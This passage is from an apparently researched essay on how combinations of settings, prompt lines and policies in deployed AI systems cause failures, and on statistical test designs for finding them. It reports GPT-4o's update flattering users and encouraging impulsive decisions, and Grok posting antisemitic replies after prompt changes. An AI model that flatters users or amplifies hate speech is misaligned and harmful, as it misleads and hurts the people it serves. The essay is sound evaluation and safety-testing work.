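At least one of the six orderings changed the model's choice on 21% of marketing questions and 98% of algebra questions, and six other subjects fell between these figures. For four subjects, Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tested all 23 alternatives to the original order. The six orderings were enough to identify 78%, 88%, 90% and 100% of the questions on which any of the 23 changed the model's choice.

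These are good results for about a quarter of the work, but they don't show that the array was responsible, because the comparison didn't include six orderings drawn at random. If 12 of a question's 23 alternatives change the answer, six random ones will include at least one of them 99.5% of the time. The model also sometimes gave different answers to an identical prompt, so some of the apparent effects of order may have been chance. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest repeating each ordering for this reason.

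Newer models may be less sensitive to the order of their instructions, but an evaluator should still record the order in which a product assembles them. Whether the assistant's persona comes before or after its medical instructions could act as an extra setting that customers never see.

### Models trained to follow changeable policies

Written policies are closer to the settings that customers change. Several research groups have trained models to follow policies whose parts can be added or removed, partly because training a separate model for every combination is impractical. Their results are useful here only where the test combinations differ from the training combinations, and the papers use "unseen" to mean several different things.

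Zhang and colleagues published an early experiment, *Controllable Safety Alignment*, in 2024. They sorted harms into eight categories and wrote policies that allowed some and forbade the rest. Eight categories have 2⁸ = 256 subsets, and writing each subset into ten hand-written templates produced 2,560 policies. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey whichever policy appeared at the start of its prompt.

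The researchers rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 1 and made the rating negative if the response broke the policy. The trained model averaged 0.408 on policies of the kind it had trained on and 0.293 on unseen ones. But the unseen policies involved weapons, drugs and sexual content, categories the researchers had held out of training, so the test measured how well the model handled new categories rather than new combinations of familiar ones. Some of the drop may also come from harder prompts, because the same model, given five examples instead of this training, fell from 0.217 to 0.141.

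Jiang and colleagues varied the mixture more deliberately when training their scoring model. They dropped categories from each policy at random and sometimes inserted new ones written for the conversation. One kind of new category made the conversation unsafe, and the other didn't. The correct label was "unsafe" if the conversation violated at least one category in the resulting policy.

They tested the resulting model on whole policies that it hadn't trained on. They measured F1, which combines the share of unsafe responses caught with the share of flags that were right, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The model scored 0.946 on CoSApien, the set of five realistic policies that Zhang and colleagues had written, and 0.758 on a harder benchmark called DynaBench. Without the category changes in training, the scores were 0.815 and 0.692, so training on many mixtures evidently helps with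 new policies. Some DynaBench policies were too long for the model, though, so a search tool picked out the 20 most relevant categories and the model received only those.

Jiang and colleagues' experiment with deleting a category also shows how much changing one category's setting affects the others. Deleting a category changed the share of conversations flagged under other categories by only two percentage points, and explicitly allowing it changed the share by four. On average, the categories behaved almost independently. The labelling rule probably contributed to this, since no category altered the meaning of another in training.

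*MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaced written rules with learned ones. Each rule is a handful of number sequences that take the place of words in the model's input, and the operator combines rules by placing their sequences side by side. The rules made two Llama models refuse requests about addiction, alcohol, betting, horror or sex, as a service for minors might want.

With five sequences per rule, the larger model refused at least 99.8% of the forbidden requests, whether one, two, three or four rules were active. It refused 4.3% of harmless requests with one rule active and 1.8% with four. But Peng and colleagues had divided the training examples evenly among all the combinations of each size, so their results show that training on combinations works, not that a model can handle combinations missing from its training.

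Their comparison with ordinary written rules is more informative, because those models had no special training. The next table gives the percentage of forbidden requests that the models refused when the prompt simply described the forbidden categories. The predictions are calculated from the first two rows, assuming that each further rule multiplies the percentage by the same factor as the second rule did.

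| Rules in the prompt | Llama 8B, measured | Llama 8B, predicted | Llama 3B, measured | Llama 3B, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7 | – | 61.7 | – |
| 2 | 62.0 | – | 51.3 | – |
| 3 | 51.7 | 50.1 | 48.8 | 42.7 |
| 4 | 44.5 | 40.5 | 41.9 | 35.5 |

The larger model followed each rule much less reliably when it had more of them. The decline continued with the third and fourth rules, so no single pair of rules can explain it. An evaluator who had tested every rule alone would have expected 77% and got 45%. Yet the results for one and two rules predict the rest fairly well, underestimating them by 1.6 to 6.4 points. As in Arif and colleagues' experiment, an evaluator can learn a good deal about the average in larger combinations from small ones. The averages could still conceal one bad trio of rules among the ten possible trios.

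### Compliance2LoRA: hiding two policies after training on one

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested new mixtures more directly in *Compliance2LoRA*. They trained a network that reads a list of safety policies and produces an adapter for a separate reasoning model. The operator switches a policy off by hiding it from the network. They trained the network on examples with no policies hidden, one hidden, all but one hidden, or all hidden, and made no examples specifically for hiding a pair.

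Pathmanathan and Huang then hid two policies at a time and counted how often the model's written reasoning still referred to each. They tested two models and only three categories, which make three pairs.

| Hidden policies | Model size | Fall in reasoning about the hidden policies | Change for the policy left on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and privacy | 1.5B | 67% and 51% | Sexual content: down 13% |
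| Misinformation and privacy | 7B | 77% and 52% | Sexual content: up 3% |
| Misinformation and sexual content | 1.5B | 61% and 42% | Privacy: up 11% |
| Misinformation and sexual content | 7B | 71% and 36% | Privacy: up 6% |
| Privacy and sexual content | 1.5B | 56% and 46% | Misinformation: down 20% |
| Privacy and sexual content | 7B | 54% and 31% | Misinformation: up 34% |

The switches worked in the right direction every time, so the network generalised to pairs. But the hidden policies kept between 23% and 69% of their mentions, and mentions of the policy left on sometimes changed too, by as much as a third. This side effect also occurred without adapters. When Pathmanathan and Huang wrote the policies into the prompt instead, removing two of them changed mentions of the remaining one by up to 64%. Separately trained models differed by up to 49%.

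Three pairs are a small sample, since the training data covers at least eight kinds of harm, which would make at least 28 pairs. The experiment also hid no sets of three. It counted what the model mentioned while reasoning, which may differ from what it tells the user. For example, hiding the policy on sexual content reduced the reasoning about it, but the answers in that category stayed safe.

### When one rule changes what another means

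In the policies discussed so far, each category is independent of the others. Real policies also contain exceptions, which are deliberate interactions between rules. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can follow such exceptions. The benchmark has 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each with three versions of a policy, and the model must list exactly the rules that the chatbot broke.

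In the simplest version, every rule applies independently. The next version adds exceptions, which can waive a rule, and conditions, which can make one stricter. For example, in a conversation about using someone's social-media posts, a rule requires the chatbot to make clear that it isn't giving legal advice. An exception waives that rule because the user faces a deadline, but requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop collecting data until a lawyer approves. The hardest version keeps this structure but uses invented concepts, so the model can't rely on familiar ideas of harm.

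OpenAI's GPT-5.5 listed exactly the right rules in 54.0% of cases with independent rules, 35.3% with exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% with invented concepts. The corresponding figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were 58.1%, 30.4% and 13.7%. These were leading models in June 2026, and their successors may do better.

The fall from 54.0% to 35.3% may not show that models struggle with dependent rules, because the policies also grew from 16 rules to 29 on average, and the added length alone could account for the whole drop. If GPT-5.5 judged each rule independently with the same accuracy, it would need about 96.2% accuracy per rule to get all 16 right 54% of the time. At that accuracy, it would get all 29 right about 33% of the time, slightly below its actual score. The same calculation gives 28% for the 33 rules in the hardest version, so length alone can't explain the actual score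 of 12.9%.

In a second set of tests, the researchers gave the model one rule at a time, along with the relevant parts of the policy. They then combined the model's judgements into a list and scored the list in the same way.

| Policy version | GPT-5.5, whole policy | GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
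| Independent rules | 54.0% | 47.8% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Exceptions and conditions | 35.3% | 51.5% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| Invented concepts | 12.9% | 12.1% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

The larger of OpenAI's two safeguard models almost never got a policy with exceptions completely right when it read the whole policy at once. When it read one rule at a time, it got everything right in 42.3% of cases. It could usually work out how an exception changed a rule when it was shown the two together, but it couldn't find and apply all the relevant connections in a policy of 29 rules.

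This result supports both sides of the argument about interactions. The intended interactions mostly involve a rule and whatever qualifies it, and models handle many of these when given little other policy text. But a model's performance on one rule also depends on how much other policy text surrounds it, which is an effect of many rules together. A tester who checked every rule with its exceptions but never ran the full policy would have badly overestimated the safeguard model's performance.

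In the version with exceptions, most models made most of their mistakes on the exception rules. They often applied an exception because a phrase seemed to trigger it, despite other evidence that it didn't apply. The simple calculation for GPT-5.5 may therefore match its score partly by luck, with exceptions harder than average and other rules easier.

### Whether a few settings account for most failures

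None of these experiments counted, failure by failure, how many instructions had to be present, as NIST's researchers did for conditions in bug reports. The answer would also depend on how we measure an interaction. For two switches A and B, let f(A, B) be the failure rate, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The usual measure is

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0),

which is zero if the effect of one switch doesn't depend on the other. A model's failure rate can give a misleading picture on this scale, because small effects can build up until they matter.

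Suppose an assistant omits a crisis line in 0.1% of relevant answers, and each of four harmless-looking style instructions multiplies the odds of an omission by five. The rate is then 0.5% with one instruction, 2.4% with two, 11% with three and 38% with all four. If the supplier accepts any omission rate below 5%, each instruction passes alone and every pair passes, but every set of three fails. By the definition used for software, this failure needs three settings. However, the instructions do not interact on the odds scale, so an evaluator who had measured each one precisely could have predicted the failure.

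The failures Wan and Wang found could be of this kind, with a blur and a misspelling each making the right answer a little less likely. Pass-or-fail grades can't distinguish that from two changes that make each other worse. Wan and Wang mention another tool, VLTest, that uses the model's output scores to separate the two cases.

Small tests of single settings and pairs can predict effects that merely add up. The results of Arif and colleagues, the steady decline in Peng and colleagues' prompted models, and the near-independence of categories in Jiang and colleagues' scoring model are all consistent with such effects. But Pathmanathan and Huang found large side effects on policies that nobody had switched off, and the safeguard model's performance collapsed on full policies because they contained many rules at once.

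The evidence suggests that a few settings at a time explain most of a model's average behaviour, though it comes mainly from small models and the errors are several percentage points. It doesn't settle whether the same is true of individual failures. Wan and Wang showed that such failures can be common among inputs that pass every simpler test, but they combined at most two changes. In software, six or fewer conditions are nearly always enough to trigger a failure, but no one has established a similar limit for instructions that a model interprets.

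## Combination failures in deployed AI systems and how to find their causes

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the combinations. Suppliers often learn about a bad combination from their users, and three suppliers have published accounts of failures that their tests missed. The accounts differ in how well they show that a combination caused the failure.

### Three failures that reached users

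On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that ran ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes to training, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

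OpenAI tested this combination before launch. Its staff usually test small training changes separately, combine them into one model, and then evaluate that model. The combined model generally did well on the automated evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. But none of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead although some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. A covering array wouldn't have helped, because OpenAI had already tested the bad combination and what it lacked was a grader that could detect sycophancy.

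OpenAI only suspected that the changes interacted. To show that they did, it would have had to train a model with each subset of the three changes named above (eight models in total) and compare how sycophantic the models were. It published no such comparison, so the new reward alone could have caused the sycophancy.

A year later, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. One of these, on 16 April 2026, added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no regression. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. On one evaluation, both Claude Opus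 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the new line, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

Anthropic wrote that the line hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". The 3% figure doesn't show that the other changes mattered, because the line might have lowered coding quality just as much without them. Showing an interaction also requires measuring the line's effect in a prompt without those changes, and Anthropic didn't publish that measurement.

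There is better evidence of an interaction for another of the three changes. From 26 March, Claude Code was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it went on deleting reasoning at every turn, so Claude kept losing the record of why it had done things. Code reviews, automated tests and staff use all missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce. One, which ran only inside the company, affected how messages were queued. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers had. This is a form of masking, as when one software fault hides another. Anthropic published no test results for this change either, but it had found the faulty code and could explain what had hidden it.

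The third change, which lowered the default for how long Claude reasons, had gone out on 4 March. Because the three changes reached different users at different times, their effects at first looked to Anthropic like a broad, inconsistent decline.

The worst of the failures involved Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. On the night of 7 July 2025, an update to the surrounding code accidentally added old instructions to Grok's prompt. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and that xAI disabled it after 16 hours. A repost of xAI's statement on the site *groks instructies* includes all 11 instructions. xAI said that it normally tests a new model alone and then with Grok's prompt and tools, but it did not say whether it had tested this update that way. Any earlier test results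 were for the prompt without the added instructions.

xAI found the cause by *ablation*, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. It blamed three of the 11 lines. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending politically correct people, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The statement gives no failure rates and no results for one or two of these lines without the others. We therefore can't tell whether any single line was enough or whether Grok needed several of them. The posts mattered too, since xAI said that the lines made Grok reinforce hate speech already in a thread. A test that used only friendly posts could have missed much of the problem.

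None of these failures began with a customer changing a safety setting. OpenAI's changes were to training, and Anthropic's failures concerned code quality. The failures illustrate how a supplier can miss the effect of several changes at once during testing, but they don't show how often safety settings interact. Grok's case is closer to a customer changing a setting, because a few lines of ordinary language changed what a deployed model would say.

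### What removing one line at a time can miss

Suppose a prompt contains two lines, A and B, and the assistant fails on 40% of hostile posts. The next table shows two possible explanations.

| Line A | Line B | Failure rate if either line is enough | Failure rate if both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | in | 40% | 40% |
| in | out | 40% | 2% |
| out | in | 40% | 2% |
| out | out | 2% | 2% |

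An evaluator who starts with the full prompt and removes one line at a time sees only the first three rows. This finds the cause if the failure needs both lines, because removing either one stops it. But if either line is enough to cause the failure, the rate stays at 40% after each removal, and both lines look harmless unless the evaluator also tests the last row, where both are removed.

Adding one line at a time to an empty prompt finds this failure but misses the one that needs both lines, just as testing the assistant's settings individually did. Using both addition and removal still isn't enough for longer prompts. If a failure needs at least one of lines A and B plus at least one of lines C and D, it persists when any one line is removed from the full prompt and doesn't appear when any one line is added to an empty prompt.

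A better procedure is to remove lines one at a time and put a line back only if the failure stops without it. In the "either line" case, the evaluator removes A, sees no change, and leaves it out. Removing B then stops the failure, so the evaluator puts it back. This takes only one test per line and always ends with a set of lines that is enough to cause the failure, but it doesn't find every such set. A supplier who deleted B and restored A would still have the problem, so the repaired prompt has to be tested as a whole.

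Language models also contain backups of this kind. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined how GPT-2 small chooses the right name in a sentence using attention heads, which are components that move information between words. The intact model favored the right name over the wrong one by a margin of 2.57. Disabling the three main heads reduced this margin by only 0.28, because backup heads took over. Disabling all eleven main and backup heads reduced it by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 expected from adding up the effects of disabling each head alone.

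Ablation can also make a part look more important than it is. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) explains that deleting one part changes what the other parts receive. If an evaluator removes the first of two filters, for example, the second receives text that would normally never reach it, and some of the resulting failures may occur because that text is unlike its usual input. The evaluator can instead replace the part with something neutral. A line in a prompt could be replaced with a harmless sentence of about the same length, so that the rest of the prompt doesn't move. But a replacement can have effects of its own, and if the supplier plans to fix the problem by deleting the line, deletion is still the right test.

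After users complained in autumn 2025 that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was getting worse, the Codex team tried to reduce the number of possible causes before looking for the right one. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team removed over 60 feature flags (internal on/off switches) and was removing 80 more. The team found several small faults but no single large cause, and believed that a combination of shifts in behaviour explained the rest. One fault, which made the model switch languages mid-sentence, affected under 0.25% of sessions. The team also checked web search and two months of prompt changes, and concluded that neither had contributed. The account suggests that the team ran these checks separately, in which case they couldn't rule out a problem that appeared only when the two were combined.

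### Measuring an interaction with a factorial design

A *full factorial design* tests every combination of the settings under study. Two on/off settings give four configurations, and six give 64. *Ablation*, which removes one line at a time from the full prompt, needs only seven prompts for six lines, but it measures each line's effect by comparing just two prompts. In the factorial design, each line appears in half of the 64 prompts, so all 64 results help measure its average effect.

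The design also shows whether one setting changes the effect of another. Suppose an evaluator tests the fitness coach on clinical questions and collects 500 answers in each configuration.

| Medical mode | Persona | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 5 | 1% |
| on | – | 10 | 2% |
| – | on | 15 | 3% |
| on | on | 60 | 12% |

Turning the persona on adds 2 percentage points when medical mode is off and 10 when it is on. The interaction, measured as before, is the difference between these two differences:

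(12 − 2) − (3 − 1) = 8 percentage points.

If the answers are independent, the standard error is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p)/500 over the four rates p, or about 1.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 12 points. With only 50 answers per configuration and the same rates, the interval would run from about −3 to 19 points, and the evaluator couldn't tell whether there was an interaction.

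The persona's average effect is 6 points, with a standard error of 0.9 points, half that of the interaction. The same ratio holds in any such design with two switches, so measuring an interaction as precisely as an average effect takes four times as many responses. Medical researchers, who use these designs to test two treatments in one trial, have the same difficulty. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, warn that such trials often have too few patients to detect interactions. They cite a review of 44 trials, in which 82% had used the design mainly to reduce the number of patients needed and only 18% mainly to study interactions.

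The answer also depends on the scale, as it did for the four style instructions that didn't interact in odds. If the combined rate in the table were 6% instead of 12%, medical mode would double the failure rate with or without the persona, but the difference of differences would be 2 percentage points. An evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the results. For a supplier that has to limit harmful answers, percentage points are usually more relevant.

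Researchers have run full factorial experiments on prompts. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) crossed two system prompts, one instructing the model to be truthful and the other to be appeasing, with four manipulative ways of phrasing a request, each present or absent. It tested all 32 conditions (2 × 2⁴) on the same tasks. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) divides a prompt into slots with alternative texts for each, runs every combination, and uses regression to estimate the effects. The regression can include interactions between texts from different slots, but not between alternative texts for the same slot, because those never appear together.

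The same limit applies to the assistant, because teen mode excludes medical mode. The table for those two switches is missing its fourth cell, where both are on, so testers cannot measure their interaction from deployable configurations, however many responses they collect.

### How small designs mix up effects

With more settings, full factorials become too large. A *fractional factorial design* runs a carefully chosen part of the full set, such as a half or a quarter. JMP's *Fractional Factorial Designs* recommends them for early screening, when testers want to find the few settings that matter most. Because the design runs fewer combinations, it can't separate some effects from others, a problem called *confounding*.

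*Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) gives the extreme example of a chemical experiment in which every run at the lower temperature also has more catalyst, so the results can't show which of the two changed the yield. Similarly, Claude Code users who switched to Opus 4.7 on its first day got the new model and the length limit together, so their complaints couldn't show which was at fault. Anthropic could separate the two only by running the model without the limit.

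A less obvious kind of confounding involves interactions. Suppose the failure rate is 12% when medical mode and persona are both on and 1% otherwise, and memory has no effect. An evaluator runs four of the eight combinations of these three switches.

| Medical mode | Persona | Memory | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | on | 1% |
| on | – | – | 1% |
| – | on | – | 1% |
| on | on | on | 12% |

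This design looks sensible, since each switch is on in two runs and off in two, and every pair of values for any two switches appears exactly once, but it makes the three switches look equally responsible for the failures. The average failure rate is 6.5% with memory on and 1% with it off, so memory seems to add 5.5 percentage points. Medical mode and persona each seem to add the same amount.

The cause is the rule that produced the memory column. Memory is on exactly when the other two switches have the same value, so its column is the same one that measures their interaction. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)* describes this as a consequence of using that column for a third factor. Running the other four combinations solves the problem, because in those runs memory seems to *reduce* failures by 5.5 points, which cancels the false increase in the first four.

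Statisticians grade two-value designs by *resolution*. The four-run design has resolution III, which means the effect of one setting can be confused with an interaction between two others. At resolution IV, single effects can be told apart from two-setting interactions, but those interactions can still be confused with each other. At resolution V, single effects and two-setting interactions can all be told apart, and only interactions of three or more settings can distort them. The 11 lines added to Grok's prompt can be present or absent in 2,048 combinations, and a resolution V design needs 128 of them. That is far more than the 12 prompts needed to remove one line at a time, but it would have shown whether any two of the lines made each other worse.

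### Arrays that point to the failing pair

Factorial designs measure effects on a rate. An evaluator who only wants to know which combination causes a failure may be able to use a smaller list of configurations. An ordinary covering array isn't designed to identify that combination. In the earlier five-row array for four on/off settings, if only row 1011 fails, any of three pairs could be responsible: B off with A on, B off with C on, or B off with D on. Each of these pairs appears only in that row.

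A *locating array* prevents such ties. Write ρ(T) for the set of rows that contain a combination T. To locate a single faulty pair, the array must contain every pair and meet the condition that

ρ(T₁) = ρ(T₂) only if T₁ and T₂ are the same pair.

In a locating array, each pair of setting values has its own pattern of failing tests. *Robustness of Recovery in Locating Array-Based Screening Experiments* (Seidel, Colbourn and Syrotiuk, 2019) starts with nine tests that cover every pair of values for three settings, one with two values and two with three. Two pairs appear only in test seven, so a failure there could come from either. Adding three tests gives every pair a different pattern, and one of those two pairs now also appears in test ten. Locating arrays can stay short for large systems. Seidel and colleagues used one with 70 tests for 100 settings with three values each.

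A locating array relies on the tester's guess about how many faulty combinations there are. For example, suppose that medical mode with persona always fails. In the assistant's 17-row array, with the persona off and the violence filter set to Low in row 17, rows 1, 5 and 12 would then fail. No other pair appears in exactly those three rows, so a tester who assumes there is only one faulty pair would identify it correctly. But more than twenty other pairs appear only in failing rows. For instance, the violence and sexual-content filters are both Off only in row 1, so the same rows would fail if that pair were also faulty.

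A *detecting array* has a stricter condition, that

ρ(T₁) ⊆ ρ(T₂) only if T₁ and T₂ are the same pair.

If T₂ is the only faulty pair, every other pair now appears in at least one passing row, which clears it. If there are more faults than expected, too many pairs remain under suspicion, so the tester learns that the assumption was wrong and doesn't mistakenly clear a faulty pair. *Constrained Detecting Arrays* compares array sizes for a shopping app with 72 possible configurations of four settings. The covering array has 13 rows, the locating array 19 and the detecting array 24.

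Constraints on settings can leave one combination permanently hidden by another, and they can also make some causes of failure impossible to separate by testing only the configurations the product allows. If every configuration with teen mode fails, the cause might be teen mode alone or teen mode with the strict sexual-content filter that always comes with it. A developer could still find out by privately testing teen mode without the strict filter, which the product's rules forbid.

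### What random noise does to the pattern

These guarantees assume that a faulty combination fails every time. Suppose that medical mode with persona fails on one clinical answer in twenty, and each row has 20 clinical prompts, each answered once. Each of the three rows then has a 64% chance of showing a failure, and all three show one only 26% of the time. There is a 15% chance that rows 1 and 5 fail and row 12 passes, which is the same pattern that medical mode with the violence filter Off would produce. An evaluator who trusted this pattern would tell customers to raise the violence filter, which wouldn't fix the failures.

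Seidel and colleagues deal with noise in two ways. First, they require any two patterns to differ in at least δ rows, a number they call the *separation*. With δ = 3, two misleading or missing results can't make one pattern look exactly like another. Second, they use measured responses instead of passes and failures, and look for the causes one at a time:

1. Start with the average response and calculate how far each row is from it.
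2. Find the value or pair of values whose rows best match those differences.
3. Add it to the model, refit all the effects, and calculate what is still unexplained.
4. Repeat until the model has a set number of terms.

They also keep many alternative models and count how often each setting appears in them, because an early wrong choice could mislead a single search.

To test this, they invented a system with ten three-value settings, five of which mattered, and added random noise. The 28-row array with a separation of 1 began to miss settings when the noise reached about 20% of the range of the responses. The 58-row array with a separation of 3 found all five at noise levels up to 50%. Seidel and colleagues take this as support for higher separation, but the second array also had about twice as many tests. They didn't try running the 28-row array twice, which would have taken about as many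 tests. The smaller array also missed one setting at 20% noise but found all five at 30%, so some of the comparisons may have depended on a single set of random errors.

For language models, I would use the array to find suspicious rows and then investigate them. If row 12 has a high failure rate, the evaluator can rerun it with more clinical prompts and change one setting at a time. In this example, turning off either medical mode or the persona lowers the rate, while changing the filters has no effect. This takes only a few extra configurations and is less work than building a detecting array for every pair. But changing one setting at a time fails when either of two settings can keep the failure going, as the table of lines A and B shows. The evaluator then has to change both settings together.

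### TCARD: 15 prompt components in 21 runs

A long prompt containing every candidate instruction may also confuse the model. In *TCARD*, Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026) designed experiments in which each prompt contains a fixed number of components. They tried the method on 15 short additions to a maths prompt, such as requests to think step by step or check the answer. With exactly three additions in each prompt, there are 455 possible prompts. They ran 21 of these on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and scored each on the same 200 school maths problems.

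The method chooses the 21 prompts so that each component appears about equally often, and so does each pair of components. A computer search swaps components in and out until these counts are as even as possible. Xie and colleagues chose how much weight to give each kind of balance by running a pilot on 50 problems, which tested each of the 15 components alone and a prompt with no components. The pilot took 800 responses, and each main experiment took 4,200, compared with 91,000 for all 455 prompts.

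Three versions of the design, tuned to find three, four or five important components, all identified the same two instructions as harmful. One was to define variables and set up equations, and the other was to organise the information in a table. Two of the versions also identified the instructions to think step by step and to solve each part separately as helpful.

Xie and colleagues then took the three best-rated and three worst-rated components from each design and tried them on new problems. The model got about 83% right with no additions. In eight of the nine designs, the worst-rated components lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.1 percentage points. The evidence that the best-rated components helped was much weaker. Their largest gain was 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6, so it could easily be chance. A random choice of 21 prompts did as well on this test as one of the tuned designs.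 Its best-rated components raised accuracy by 1.1 points, and its worst-rated components lowered it by 6.7. Xie and colleagues attribute this to luck, because the random design's estimates were too uneven to trust in advance.

The version tuned to find three components did worst in the case study, where it should have done best. It fit its own 21 results most closely, but it was the only design whose harmful prompt didn't clearly lower accuracy, and its helpful prompt didn't raise it. The paper still recommends this tuning as the default for prompts with three components and cites the case study as support, but I don't think the results support that recommendation.

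The estimates cover only single components. Each prompt of three components contains three pairs, so 21 prompts can contain at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs, and at least 42 pairs never appear. The pairs that do appear usually occur only once or twice, which is too few times to separate their interactions from the components' own effects. The estimates are also relative, because every prompt has exactly three components and adding one means leaving out another. If all 15 components lowered accuracy equally, their estimated effects would all be zero.

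A safety team could use a design like this to screen a long written policy for lines that do serious damage on their own, but the design would probably miss the fitness coach's failure. If medical mode and persona were two of the 15 components, they would appear together in only 13 of the 455 prompts, and a random sample of 21 prompts would include none of those 13 more than half the time.

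## Building a test plan and stating what it shows

Tracing a known failure takes only a few extra configurations. Testing before a launch is harder, because the evaluator must use a fixed budget to draw accurate conclusions about thousands of configurations that nobody will run. If the budget for the ten-setting assistant is 300,000 responses and each configuration takes 2,500, the evaluator can test only 120 of the 9,216 deployable configurations.

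### Three ways to spend 300,000 responses

The evaluator could spread the responses evenly over all 9,216 configurations, concentrate them on a pairwise array, or test a random sample of configurations. The table is based on an array of 20 rows. Covering all pairs takes 17, and the evaluator adds three more, such as the supplier's default and the configurations used by the supplier's two largest customers.

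| Plan | Configurations | Responses each | Failure rate ruled out in every tested configuration, if nothing fails | Configurations never run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 9,216 | about 33 | 31% | 0 |
| Pairwise array | 20 | 15,000 | 0.04% | 9,196 |
| Random sample | 300 | 1,000 | 0.87% | 8,916 |

The percentages hold with 95% confidence for all the tested configurations together. They also assume a new, randomly drawn prompt for every response.

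All three plans would find the fitness coach's unsafe answer. If 4% of prompts are clinical and 12% of clinical answers fail when medical mode and persona are both on, the first and third plans would each produce about 320 of these failures, and the array about 216. In the first plan, though, no configuration would look bad on its own, because each gets only one or two clinical prompts. The evaluator would have to pool results from the 2,048 configurations with both switches on.

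The plans differ more in how likely they are to catch failures that need three settings. In an earlier example, teen mode and code execution together let self-harm instructions through, but only when the self-harm filter was Off. The 17-row array contains none of the 128 configurations with that combination, and the three added rows would include one only by chance. A random sample of 300 would include at least one 98.5% of the time, and the first plan runs all 128.

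If the evaluator tested every configuration and all 300,000 responses passed, they could say with 95% confidence that at most nine configurations have a failure rate of 1% or more. Ten such configurations would get at least 320 responses between them, and the chance of all of those passing is at most 0.99³²⁰, or about 4%.

But a test this large will almost certainly find some failures. At an overall failure rate of 0.05%, it would find about 150, mostly in different configurations. One failure in 33 responses is compatible with any failure rate from about 0.1% to 16%, so the evaluator couldn't tell which of those configurations were dangerous without testing them again. In Abdulkadir's full grid, even 50 malware prompts per configuration were too few to rank seven configurations that had no filter and different safety paragraphs. Their measured failure rates were between 46% and 54%, and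 chance alone typically moves such a rate by about seven points.

With the array, the evaluator can say, "In these 20 configurations, which contain every allowed pair of values, fewer than 0.04% of responses to prompts like those tested are failures." This is a strong claim, and it may be what the customers using those configurations need. Extending it to the other 9,196 configurations requires the four assumptions behind covering arrays, some of which don't hold for the assistant.

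### What a random sample shows

The random sample supports a claim about untested configurations without any assumption about how settings interact. Suppose first that the test is repeatable, so each configuration either always passes or always fails. If a share q of deployable configurations fail, one drawn uniformly at random passes with probability 1 − q, and 300 of them all pass with probability

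(1 − q)³⁰⁰.

If 1% of deployable configurations fail (q = 1%), the chance that 300 tests all pass is 4.9%. An evaluator who sees 300 passes and no failures can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that at most about 1% of deployable configurations fail.

The total number of configurations doesn't appear in the formula, so the same 300 passes would support the same claim about a product with a billion configurations. Researchers can therefore measure systems whose configurations they could never list in full. Halin and colleagues cite a study that compiled over 42,000 random Linux kernels and found only 226 that produced no compiler warnings.

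One per cent of 9,216 is still about 92 configurations, and the sample doesn't show which ones they are. They could also share the same settings. For example, 64 deployable configurations combine teen mode with the violence filter Off and both browsing and code execution on. If those were the only ones that failed, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them 12% of the time. The evaluator's statement about the product would then be true, but every teenager using those configurations would still be exposed to the failure.

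A real assistant can respond differently to the same prompt, so the evaluator has to define a bad configuration by its failure rate. A configuration with failure rate r fails at least once in 1,000 responses with probability 1 − (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰. Dividing the 1% limit by this probability accounts for bad configurations that didn't fail during testing.

| Failure rate that counts as bad | Chance that 1,000 responses reveal it | Most that can be bad, if all 300 are clean | Number out of 9,216 |
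|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% | 0.99% | 92 |
| 0.3% | 95% | 1.05% | 96 |
| 0.1% | 63% | 1.6% | 145 |
| 0.01% | 10% | 10.4% | 962 |

For this calculation, each configuration needs its own random draw of prompts from a large pool.

If one of the 300 configurations fails a repeatable test, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%. Fixing that configuration and counting it as a pass doesn't bring the limit back down, because the evaluator fixed only the problem that the sample happened to reveal. The evaluator needs to test a fresh sample after the fix.

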